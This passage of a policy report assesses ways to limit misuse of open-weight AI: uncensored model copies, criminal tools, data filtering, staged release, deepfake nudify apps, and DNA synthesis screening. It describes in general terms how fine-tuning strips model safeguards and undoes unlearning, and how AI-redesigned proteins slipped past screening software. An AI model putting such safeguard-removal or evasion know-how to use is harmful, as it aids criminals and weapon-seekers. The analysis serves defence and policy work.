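If Hugging Face deletes an original model, an average of 2.4 compressed copies remain, usually under other people's accounts. Removing everything from the three biggest copiers' accounts would do more, deleting about 4,200 copies, but it would leave nearly 4,000, along with all the originals, from which anyone could make new copies. The second-largest copier and its 936 copies have disappeared from Hugging Face since the researchers collected their data. Garcia and colleagues expect its models to survive elsewhere, which is plausible, but they counted copies at one point in time and did not follow any model through a takedown.

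The study also found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing software, that use or recommend an uncensored model. It classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning that their developers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware, and the rest as ambiguous. Many of the ambiguous ones are general chatbots or document-processing tools, whose users may just be tired of models that refuse harmless requests.

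These numbers are estimates. No human checked GPT-5's classifications, and the study left out other hosting sites and private channels. Models labeled "uncensored" also don't always comply with unsafe requests. Garcia and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Sokhansanj in which such models complied with 74.1% of them. Even when a model complies, its answer may not be useful, and 41% of the repositories contain models with only three to eight billion parameters.

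### What criminals use

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), Lin, Li and colleagues mapped how 17,104 models on Hugging Face derive from one another and from known datasets, then used these connections to predict which models lack safeguards. They identified 11,598, and all 84 that they checked at random were uncensored. This total is much higher than the number of originals in the 10a Labs study, partly because it includes models that never had safeguards. The most popular, with over 19 million downloads, is an ordinary base model from the French company Mistral, so download counts are a poor measure of criminal demand.

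Their evidence of criminal use is more direct. On three underground forums, they found 32 listings about uncensored models, mostly for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced members taught newcomers to build cheap alternatives to WormGPT and FraudGPT, chatbots that criminals sell to each other. The researchers also found 52 web applications that ran on uncensored models. These findings show that criminals use such models, but not how much harm results or how often criminals prefer them to closed models.

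In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several large banks and other financial institutions in South Korea within days. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source Chinese tool for testing network security, powered by a DeepSeek model. By contrast, the Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic exposed in 2025 used a closed model. Counting known cases would not show whether attackers prefer open or closed models, because developers of closed models can see misuse on their own servers and publish accounts of it, while misuse of a downloaded model comes to light only if investigators recover the attacker's tools.

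Uncensored copies probably matter most to individuals and less skilled criminals, who could not remove the safeguards themselves. A state can modify a model itself, so it gains little from other people's copies, though it does gain from the original release.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

The *Deep Ignorance* experiments of 2025 tested filtering dangerous material out of training data as a safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text that could help someone make a biological weapon. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, as an attacker might. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. Filtering didn't reduce the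 models' performance on unrelated subjects.

Later tests support the method but show its limits. When researchers at Anthropic filtered material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data, their model lost about a third of its advantage over random guessing on a test of dangerous knowledge. Filtering also can't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplies, for instance through a search tool. In a November 2025 update to their safety report, Bengio and colleagues add that filtering may work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop a weapon, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text.

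Dangerous knowledge is harder to filter out of training data for hacking than for biology. A developer can leave out specialised papers on pathogens and still have a good general model, but much of the knowledge needed to find software flaws is also needed to write good software, which is what many customers pay for.

Another approach, tamper-resistant training, leaves the knowledge in the model but is meant to make removing the safeguards as hard as retraining the model. So far it has not worked well. Bengio and colleagues report that with fewer than 100 training examples, attackers can reverse "unlearning", which is meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Tse and colleagues warn that the usual tests can make such defences look more durable than they are.

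Filtering training data is the only safeguard here that has a good chance of surviving in every copy. But it helps only with future models, not the unfiltered ones already in circulation. It also makes models less useful to honest users, because a vaccine researcher may need the same facts as an attacker.

### Testing and staged release

Ordinary safety tests measure a model as its developer intends people to use it. For an open-weight model, the developer has to ask what a capable attacker could turn it into. Tse and colleagues recommend three steps:

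1. The developer attacks its own model, removing its safeguards and training it further for dangerous tasks.
2. It compares the result with tools that people can already get, to estimate how much danger the release would add.
3. It repeats the tests whenever the model, its training data or its tools change materially.

OpenAI did something similar before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, found that version weaker than its closed model o3, and went ahead with the release.

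The comparison in the second step is reasonable for one release but can mislead over a series. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every developer can argue that its own release changes little, while the total danger keeps growing. Tse and colleagues acknowledge this and ask developers to review the trend periodically. Testers also can't anticipate every tool and technique that people will later combine with the weights. If they discover a serious danger after release, they can warn defenders but can't withdraw the model.

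Staged release is meant to give defenders time, and it lets the developer reconsider before publishing the weights. Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held back the weights while it completed safety work. Z.AI gave selected security partners access first, then widened access through its own servers, and published the weights last. By mid-October Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model on its cyber index, so the delay was about two months at most. That is enough time for defenders to repair some of the flaws the model can find, but not for a hospital to replace its old computers.

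An independent body would need only early access to the model and the power to postpone a release to check both measures. European law already requires evaluations for the largest models. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for cyber risk. *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, published by The Next Web in August 2026, reported that the framework did not cover open models.

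### Hosting platforms and commercial sellers

Tse and colleagues see hosting platforms as the natural place to control access after a model is released. A platform could look for uncensored models instead of waiting for complaints, remove compressed copies along with the original, and verify the identity of people who download the most dangerous models. Lin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Hugging Face acted against uncensored models only after users reported them.

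Such rules could make uncensored models much less convenient, and the 10a Labs findings suggest that convenience matters. Governments could enforce them, since Hugging Face and Ollama are established companies with a presence in the United States. The main weakness is that people can move elsewhere. Lin and colleagues found that 33% of the uncensored models on Hugging Face had already spread to at least one of five other platforms, and anyone can share weights directly. Hosting rules would therefore mainly stop casual users and have little effect on organised criminals, who need only one copy.

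They would also affect many harmless projects. One of the three largest copiers is a service that has converted more than 26,000 models, mostly ordinary ones. Security testers need models that will attack a system, and novelists may want one that will write a violent scene. A rule aimed at models with specific dangerous abilities would spare most of these people, but a platform can't easily tell from a file's description what the model can do.

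Companies that sell access to uncensored models are easier to hold responsible than anonymous accounts on Hugging Face, because they have assets, a reputation and customer records. Venice.ai, for example, commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model, with a reported refusal rate of 2.2%, and sells it alongside mainstream models. Garcia and colleagues found 77 GitHub projects that use the company's service or this model, including at least one clone of WormGPT.

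A revised European directive on product liability applies to products that enter the market after 9 December 2026. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, reads it as making companies that deploy modified models liable for the harm they cause. A victim would still have to show that the product was defective, which may be difficult if an uncensored model did what its seller advertised. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it wouldn't apply to most of the accounts in the 10a Labs study. Liability can lead a company to check its customers or withdraw a product, but withdrawal wouldn't remove the 73 copies of Venice.ai's model that other people have put on Hugging Face.

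### Limits on release

A government could also forbid developers to publish the weights of models above a certain level of danger. Tse and colleagues propose a voluntary version with three zones. A developer would publish a green model in full, release a yellow one in stages or only to approved users, and suspend the release of a red one. The limits would be lower than for closed models, since nobody can monitor a published model or ban its users. *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 proposal from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, similarly recommends making openness depend on demonstrated safety.

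Limiting the release of weights is the only measure that fully prevents people from removing a dangerous model's safeguards, provided nobody steals the weights. But it works only if every developer able to build such models observes the limit. CFG notes that one company may freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. If the United States alone banned such releases, attackers could download a Chinese model instead. A ban would also not affect models already in circulation, and it would deprive honest users of more than any other option would.

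### The case for openness

Honest users would lose a lot without open-weight models. Some research on how models reason internally requires direct access to the weights, and AISI says some of its own safety research depends on that access. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims about an open-weight model without asking permission.

Security teams also benefit because they can adapt an open-weight model to their own network and run it without sending details of their weaknesses to another company. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach in 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He gives the example of a ransomware gang that changes its methods in a week, which a hospital can't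 do.

Open-weight models also put downward pressure on prices. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Criminals can benefit from these savings too, but they are a minority of users. A school or ministry with its own copy also doesn't have to worry that a foreign company will raise the price, change the model or cut off access.

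Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, builds on this last point. The "open-weight paradox" is that restricting access may reduce the safety it is meant to protect. The argument has four steps:

1. Most countries can't train frontier models. Only 30 countries have public cloud regions with GPUs, and the United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance.
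2. Open-weight models are therefore one of the few ways for these countries to have AI that they control.
3. If rich countries restrict the models without offering an alternative, demand will move to informal channels, foreign cloud services and providers outside Western regulation.
4. Regulators will then see less of what people do with AI, while the danger may not fall in proportion.

Gomes adds that closed models have the same weakness. In one experiment, researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards for less than $0.20.

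The first two steps are convincing. The third has less support, because much of the evidence is about other things. Gomes cites chip smuggling, which involves hardware, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that their staff used prohibited public AI tools. Neither shows what people would do if developers stopped publishing only their most dangerous models. The comparison with GPT-3.5 Turbo also omits an important difference: OpenAI can screen customers' fine-tuning data and close their accounts.

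Gomes would keep the weights open and put the controls in hardware such as FlexHEG. But FlexHEG has not been built yet, and it would exempt the small clusters on which people run most uncensored models, so it can't yet replace limits on release. Gomes's argument is strongest against broad restrictions, since most models are not nearly dangerous enough to justify depriving whole countries of them.

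### American and Chinese policy

In 2026 the strongest open-weight models came from China, and American policy has focused on their origin. The House report, which the Republican chairmen of two committees published on 20 November, examines how Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor use Chinese models. It warns that American companies are becoming dependent on them, much as rural telephone companies once depended on cheap Huawei equipment, which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. It recommends keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and building American alternatives (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). A bill that advanced in September would also promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, 2026, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source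 AI race*).

These measures may reduce dependence and protect companies from hidden flaws, but they would hardly affect malicious actors, who don't follow procurement rules. More American open-weight models could even add to the supply of modified models. Of the modified models in the 10a Labs study, 57% derive from Western models and 38% from Chinese ones, and Meta's Llama is the largest Western source. The Chinese share of new repositories rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in mid-2025, then settled at around half. Garcia and colleagues attribute this to the wide use of Alibaba's Qwen models rather than to a preference for Chinese models.

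China's government has encouraged openness without ruling out restrictions. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that when President Xi Jinping called for open source in July, he also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Guidance from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, asks model providers and open-source communities to agree on common rules, explain the risks to users and specify prohibited uses. This advice is sensible for honest users, but criminals can ignore it.

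On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approvals for offering a model online and for releasing its weights. DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed ones. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the policy restricts the release of weights under certain conditions. DeepSeek wrote these rules and applies them itself, so their value depends on whether it ever withholds a model it would have profited from releasing.

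The Chinese government may soon have a stronger tool. In October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that the controls would cover transferring a model abroad but not using it through a website or programming interface. Days later, an account affiliated with state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas.

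The purpose seems to be to control Chinese technology more than to prevent misuse, but the effect could be similar. If Beijing refused to register the most capable Chinese models, attackers elsewhere would have to wait longer for comparable open-weight models. The researchers, hospitals and small companies that now use open-weight models would also have to wait longer, and they would have to rely more on services run by American or Chinese firms.

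## Sexual deepfakes: model hosts, app stores and payment companies

Open-weight image models became widely available in 2022, and people soon used them to make sexual deepfakes, which are realistic sexual images or videos of real people made without their consent. A UNICEF survey estimated that 1.2 million children had been targeted across 11 countries (cited in Mantzarlis, 2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*). Governments, app stores and payment companies have already acted at almost every step between the developer and the victim, so there is some evidence of what duties on the companies involved can achieve.

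### From an open model to a victim

The supply chain, much of which Kamachee, Casper and colleagues trace in *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), usually runs as follows:

1. A developer trains a model on images that include pornography and publishes the weights. Stability AI did this with Stable Diffusion 1.0 in August 2022. The model came with a filter for sexual images, but anyone with a copy could switch it off.
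2. Someone adapts the model to produce sexual images or the likeness of a particular person. Most people do this with a LoRA, a small add-on file that changes what the model produces. Since late 2022, three to five photographs of a person have been enough.
3. A hosting platform such as Civitai or Hugging Face distributes the adapted model.
4. A company builds a "nudify" app or website, which turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude.
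5. Other companies provide what the business needs, such as a domain name, a place in an app store and a way to take payments. Some sites also use sign-in services from companies like Google or Apple, which save visitors from creating a new account.
6. The user shares the image, or threatens to.

A person with some technical skill can run the model at home and skip the fourth and fifth steps, but many people rely on the websites. In August 2024 San Francisco sued the owners of 16 of them, which had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024). Victims can seldom find out which site produced an image, because the images have no marks identifying the site. This makes it hard to sue the operator, which is one reason to act against the tools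 directly.

### What developers put into their models

Kamachee and colleagues compared three generations of Stable Diffusion by counting the adapted versions of each on Civitai. They counted versions tagged "NSFW" (not safe for work, which mostly means sexual) separately.

| Version | Sexual images in the training data | NSFW models | NSFW models for each other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x (2022) | Largely unfiltered | 37,075 | 0.49 |
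| 2.x (from November 2022) | Filtered out | 186 | 0.20 |
| XL (2023) | Not disclosed | 19,015 | 0.69 |

The fall from 37,075 to 186 overstates the effect of filtering, because version 2 was unpopular for every purpose. The ratios imply that Civitai had only about 930 other models based on version 2, compared with about 76,000 for version 1. Relative to other uses, sexual use fell by about 60%.

Filtering was probably one reason version 2 was unpopular. Users complained on Reddit that it couldn't produce sexual images and was poor at depicting celebrities. Kamachee and colleagues infer that Stability AI then went back to training on sexual material. If so, a developer that filters its data may lose users to one that doesn't, which is an argument for a rule that applies to all developers.

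Developers of video models seem to be repeating the pattern. In late 2025, Wan 2.x, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, accounted for 62% of the NSFW results and 41% of the other results when the researchers searched for video models on Civitai and an archive of it. Alibaba's technical report has one sentence on filtering sexual content. The researchers also read the public reports on nine other popular families of open-weight video models, and none of the ten developers described training its model to resist sexual fine-tuning or releasing it in stages. The search results are only a rough guide to abuse, because most sites don't record whether the person in a video consented.

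At least one American state, Arkansas, has a law, dated April 2025, that lets the attorney general sue the developer or provider of an image generator used to make a deepfake if it lacked "reasonable safeguards". Such a law can also apply to closed models, which need safeguards too. After late December 2025, people used the image editor in xAI's Grok, a closed model, to make as many as 7,751 sexualised images in an hour.

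### How banned models stay available

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, read the policies of seven hosting platforms, listed every use that at least one of them prohibits or restricts, and searched for image models advertised for those uses. By the end of May 2026 they had found 23,947 such models on eight platforms, counting copies and different versions separately. They sorted the models with GPT-5, which was right in about 90% of the cases that human experts checked.

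Only 935 of these models, or 4%, target the likeness of real people. About 76% are for sexual content, much of which is legal and which some of the platforms allow. About 38% imitate copyrighted characters or other protected material, and many models belong to both groups. The researchers put 1,105 in a category for minors in sexual contexts.

Platforms had copied 40.76% of the models from one another. The most important collector is CivArchive, which began as a way to preserve models that Civitai and other platforms had removed. It publishes no content rules. CivArchive lists 8,318 of the models in the study, and Civitai had already banned 997 of these (11.99%). This percentage does not measure how many banned models survive, because Wang and colleagues did not count the ones that had disappeared everywhere.

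Civitai tightened its rules on 23 April 2025. The next day, CivArchive added a huge batch of models from Civitai, which made up 79% of the studied models it gained that month. Wang and colleagues call this a migration and suggest that the new rules influenced where developers chose to publish. It looks more like a mass backup, because developers kept publishing models of the kinds studied on Civitai, with 451 new ones in April and 446 in May. These counts may omit models that Civitai deleted before the researchers collected their data, so they can't show how strictly Civitai applied the new rules.

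CivArchive also depends on a mainstream company, Hugging Face. It stores few files itself and mainly sends users to copies there, and the researchers traced 3,820 of these files to only 424 accounts. Hugging Face prohibits sexual content made without consent and relies on user reports. But 80% of the project folders that held these files had a missing or empty description, and people are unlikely to report a file if they can't tell what it does.

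Wang and colleagues propose that platforms share digital fingerprints of banned files, so that when one platform bans a file, the others remove it too. This would work well against the mass copying that CivArchive relies on, but less well against someone who slightly alters a file before uploading it, since that changes the fingerprint.

### What payment companies achieved at Civitai

In May 2025 Civitai banned all models designed to recreate real people. Kamachee and colleagues attribute the decision to new regulations and pressure from payment processors, and the news site 404 Media reported that a credit card processor had stopped handling Civitai's payments. Civitai had hosted such models for years, so the threat to its income was probably decisive. 404 Media called the ban a "major blow" to nonconsensual AI pornography.

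Users then organised to save more than 5,000 of the banned models and upload them to Hugging Face, where some remained for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests. A year after the ban, Wang and colleagues found only 935 models of real people across all eight platforms. Hugging Face may have deleted most of the others by then. But uploaders may also have removed the names and descriptions that the researchers searched for, so the lower number is weak evidence that the ban worked.

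Payment companies could also put pressure on model developers. Wang and colleagues found 1,393 external links in model descriptions, and 43% of them led to services such as Patreon and Ko-fi, where developers sell images, better versions of their models or custom training. One network of 668 models advertised a price list for custom work and displayed 914 finished commissions. Losing payment services would hurt a business like that but have little effect on people who share models for free.

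### Repeated removals from app stores

Apple and Google both prohibit nudify apps. But in January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, found 55 on Google's store and 47 on Apple's, according to the Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026). Users had downloaded them more than 700 million times, and they had earned $117 million, of which the stores take a share. Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps* reports that, in response, Apple removed 24 apps and Google suspended several.

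When the group searched again in April, about 40% of the apps in its results could show women nude or scantily clad. Apple then removed 15 apps and Google removed seven, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. The Campaign for Accountability found that the stores had promoted some of the apps through their own advertisements and search suggestions.

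In July San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, demanded that Apple remove eight more apps and Google five. Most were marketed as face-swapping tools, and their sexual functions appeared only when someone used them. 9to5Mac's *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps* reports that Apple removed three and contacted the developers of four others.

These searches show that one round of removals is not enough, but each used a different method, so their numbers don't show whether nudify apps became rarer between January and July. Apple says it rejects many such apps before they reach the store, but in each of these cases outsiders found the apps that its reviewers had missed. The stores can look for these apps more easily than a site that hosts anonymous files can. They know who each developer is, can test an app before approving it, and can close the developer's account.

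Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026) explains that Chiu's letters to Apple and Google concern the app stores' payment systems more than content moderation. The nudify apps charge users through those systems, and Chiu argues that California law prohibits supporting services that create deepfake pornography. The letters gave Apple and Google 28 days to remove the apps and end their relationships with the developers. If courts accept Chiu's argument, it could also apply to an ordinary card processor that keeps serving a nudify website after a warning.

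### Lawsuits against the operators

San Francisco's lawsuit against the websites has partly succeeded. By June 2025, ten sites were offline or blocked in California. One company, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000 and never to run such a site again, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). Some domain registrars, the companies that sell web addresses, had helped the city voluntarily.

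Progress then slowed, and by February 2026 the total had risen by only one, to 11. Chiu told Mantzarlis that the sites were shut "at least in California". Two defendants had settled, the city expected to win by default against at least three others, and it was still trying to deliver the court papers to another. These numbers also don't show how many visitors moved to a different site.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, told Fortune (2024) that the city could use a default judgment to obtain orders affecting registrars, web hosts and payment processors, which would effectively close a site even if its owner never appeared in court. This is probably the most practical way to act against a site owner abroad, because the city doesn't have to find the owner or collect a fine.

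The federal government can also seize a web address, as the Justice Department did in June 2026 with sites that published sexual deepfakes of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). A seizure stops people everywhere from reaching the site at that address, whereas a block in California affects only people there. The operator can still register a new address, but has to win back its visitors.

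### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones. In September 2026 James Strahler of Ohio, the first person convicted under the Act, received 15 years in prison (Cole, 2026, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). Strahler also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, so other offenders are unlikely to get a similar sentence for publishing a deepfake alone.

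Since 19 May 2026 the Act has also required websites and apps that provide a forum for user content to remove nonconsensual intimate images when a victim requests it. The request must include enough information to find the image, a statement that the victim believes in good faith that it is nonconsensual, and contact details (National Law Review). The platform must then remove the image within 48 hours, along with any identical copies it knows of, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), which enforces this part of the Act. Each violation can cost a platform up to $53,088 (Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online*, 2026).

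The day after the duty took effect, the FTC sent warning letters to 12 nudify companies that seemed to have no way for victims to request removal. The letters were not formal findings that the companies had broken the law. In September the agency published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which asks victims to report platforms that miss the deadline. No lawsuit over the removal duty seems to have followed by early December 2026.

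The duty fits social networks better than nudify companies. A tool that makes an image and gives it to one user may not be a "forum". If it is, its operator could answer the FTC's specific complaint by adding a removal form to the website, and then continue to make nudes. The duty also starts only after a victim has found an image, and it doesn't extend to copies on other platforms or on someone's phone. It doesn't apply to model files either, because a file of weights is not an intimate image.

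Advocates for online speech worry that platforms will remove too much. Someone could use a false request to suppress a lawful image, such as a news photograph, and the 48-hour deadline leaves platforms little time to check. A platform risks a large fine for keeping an unlawful image but no comparable penalty for deleting a lawful one.

### Banning the tools

Some governments have concluded that removing images after the fact is not enough. The British government announced plans in December 2025 to criminalize creating or supplying nudification tools. Tech Jack Solutions reports that European Union negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026 on amendments to the AI Act that add a ban on AI systems that generate nonconsensual sexual images.

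Under a ban on tools, a prosecutor has to show only what the tool does and doesn't have to trace an image to the site that made it. The ban can also apply before anyone has been harmed. However, the banned tools are hard to define. A site that offers only to undress people is easy to classify, but a general image editor may be able to do the same thing if its safeguards fail.

xAI sued over this question in July 2026, seeking to block Minnesota's ban as a violation of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, has no sympathy for nudify apps or for xAI, but considers the law "ridiculously overbroad" and thinks xAI is probably right. A ban would be easier to defend if it depended on how a company designs and advertises its product, or on whether it has reasonable safeguards, than if it covered anything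 capable of making such an image.

In August 2026 a federal appeals court panel held that the First Amendment protects home possession of AI-generated child abuse images that depict no real child, though the defendant still faced charges for producing and distributing them. Laws against sexual deepfakes are easier to defend on this point because a deepfake has an identifiable victim.

### Payment companies and lawful speech

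Civitai's ban covered every model of a real person, including models for satire or self-portraits. No American law required a ban that broad. Critics of financial pressure object that it lets a few private companies forbid speech that legislators have chosen not to ban or could not ban under the constitution. A website that loses its card payments gets no trial and may not find another payment company. Payment companies lose little by dropping a lawful customer, so they have reason to drop any that might cause a scandal. In July 2025 the online game shop Itch.io hid all its adult games from its search pages after pressure from payment companies, though many of the games were lawful.

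One answer is that companies that take a share of the money are already involved. If an app store earns a commission on every fake nude, refusing that commission is not censorship in the way that a government order would be. This argument is convincing for businesses that exist to make nonconsensual images. A payment company can refuse to serve them without resolving difficult questions about free speech. One of the sites that San Francisco sued, for example, told customers that it could get them a woman's nudes without the trouble of dating her.

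It is less convincing for a hosting platform, where lawful and unlawful uses are mixed. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that a model needs the same or very similar abilities to make consensual sexual images as non-consensual ones. A payment company that demands that a platform eliminate all risk is therefore also asking it to remove lawful adult work.

Court orders offer more protection because a judge reviews the evidence and the operator can respond, but they are slow. Eighteen months into San Francisco's case, Chiu was still waiting for the default judgments. Court orders may also face constitutional challenges, according to legal experts cited in the Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025). A warning that names particular apps and sets a deadline, like Chiu's letters to Apple and Google, is a reasonable compromise if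 the developers can contest it. Developers can contest a claim about one app much more easily than a website can contest a payment company's general unease about the whole site.

### Displacement and friction

Banned models reappear elsewhere and removed apps have successors, but Kamachee and colleagues reject the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument that these measures only move the problem around. They compare sexual deepfakes with digital piracy, where determined people can always find a free copy. Research they cite found that removing links to pirated material from search results still raised legal sales by 11–14%, because many people gave up when the search became harder.

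The comparison with piracy is imperfect because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, while there is no lawful substitute for a fake nude of a classmate. The effect could therefore be larger or smaller. Friction probably matters more here, though, because many offenders are teenagers with little technical skill. A boy acting on impulse may use an app that his phone's store recommends. He is less likely to look for an unfamiliar website and find a way to pay it, and much less likely to install an image model and an add-on file.

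Investigators found more than 3,000 real and AI-generated abuse images on Strahler's devices, and he continued to harass women after an earlier arrest. A stalker that persistent will probably find another tool if an app is unavailable, and so will a gang that uses fake nudes for extortion. For these people, prosecution is more promising than making the tools harder to get, though it is little use against a state that wants to humiliate a politician or journalist.

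App stores and payment services are the most useful places to act against casual offenders, because there are few of them and a nudify business needs them to reach ordinary customers. Pressure on hosting platforms does less, because one surviving copy of a model can be used to run a new website. It is hard to tell how much any of these measures has reduced the harm, since the figures cover models, apps and websites, not victims. Regular surveys of schoolchildren would be a better measure, because banning an app does not help a girl whose classmate switches to a website.

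## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who uses AI to plan a biological attack still has to make something physical, so safety requirements can apply to a material the attacker needs, whichever model gave the advice. The main candidate is synthetic DNA, which specialised companies make to order from a sequence the customer sends. A sequence is a string of nucleotides, the chemical "letters" that make up nucleic acids (DNA and the related molecule RNA). Laboratories use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines, gene therapies and diagnostic tests.

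### Why DNA could be a chokepoint

Making a biological weapon has always required rare knowledge, and AI could make that knowledge more common. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined Nobel laureates and the heads of American DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter, FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Senator Jon Ossoff (2026) quotes the letter's warning that the knowledge barriers may "meaningfully erode".

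The evidence that AI helps people make biological weapons is mixed. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, describes a trial in which 153 novices did eight weeks of laboratory work, some of them with language models from mid-2025. The models did not substantially help with the full set of tasks needed to make a virus, but the people who had them did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. Models have improved a lot since then. Researchers have also used Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes, to design working viruses that infect bacteria. That is still far from designing a virus that could cause a human pandemic, and no one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

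The materials needed to build a virus have become much cheaper. Microbiologists first built poliovirus from scratch in 2002, at a cost of $300,000, and IFP estimates that the same materials now cost under $1,000.

The Sentinel Bio staff who wrote the essay helped compare synthetic DNA with more than 200 other points where a control might work, from pipettes to safety cabinets. DNA ranked best because almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires it, and because an order reveals something about what the customer wants to make. Gene-length DNA is also too difficult to make at home. About 200 companies sell it, 33% of them in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union. The essay's writers have a stake in DNA's ranking because Sentinel Bio funds DNA screening projects and helped pay for the trial.

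### What a supplier checks

Suppliers that screen follow much the same procedure, which *CRC-Screen* (2026) and *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* both describe:

1. The customer submits a sequence and gives their name and institution.
2. Software compares the order with lists of "sequences of concern", mostly from dangerous pathogens and toxins. It looks at both the DNA and the protein that the DNA encodes.
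3. The supplier checks whether the customer and institution are genuine and whether the stated purpose is plausible.
4. If the software finds a close match, a member of staff reviews the order and may ask for more information, refuse it or report it.

A match does not prove bad intent, because a vaccine developer may need the same sequence as an attacker. But the supplier has more evidence about a customer's purpose than a cloud provider, which can see how many chips a customer uses but not what it uses them for.

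Suppliers do not all screen orders against the same lists. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, a voluntary group of suppliers, software makers and scientists, has classified more than 1.1 million sequences to give governments a common standard. Without a common standard, cautious suppliers lose honest customers to competitors with laxer screening.

### Proteins redesigned by AI

Screening software checks whether an ordered sequence resembles known threats. AI tools for protein design make this check less reliable because they can propose a protein with nearly the same shape as a natural one but a different sequence.

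In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), a team led by Microsoft, used open-source software to create variants of known dangerous proteins. They submitted more than 75,000 variants to four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study: Potentially dangerous AI-generated proteins are not always recognised*. Thousands passed undetected. The team and the makers of the screening systems then developed software updates that greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to work like the originals.

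The experiment took place entirely on computers. Nobody made the proteins, so it did not show that any variant would be harmful. It tested the software without the accompanying staff and customer checks, and it tested single proteins, not whole viruses. A later laboratory study, which used harmless proteins as stand-ins, suggested that the design tools may not yet be able to change a protein enough to escape the updated software while keeping the protein functional.

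In July 2026, much of the same team published a harder test, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026). They cut 5,505 sequences, nearly all of them redesigned versions of dangerous proteins, into about 700,000 fragments to imitate a customer who orders a gene in pieces. They did the same with 1,036 harmless sequences. A sequence counted as caught if the software flagged at least one of its fragments.

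They scored the tools with a measure called Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which penalises both missed threats and false alarms:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP is the number of dangerous sequences the tool flagged, TN the number of harmless ones it passed, FP the number of harmless ones it flagged, and FN the number of dangerous ones it missed. A perfect tool scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about 0. On a test with 100 dangerous and 100 harmless sequences, a tool that sorted 90 of each correctly would score 0.8, and one that got 75 of each right would score 0.5.

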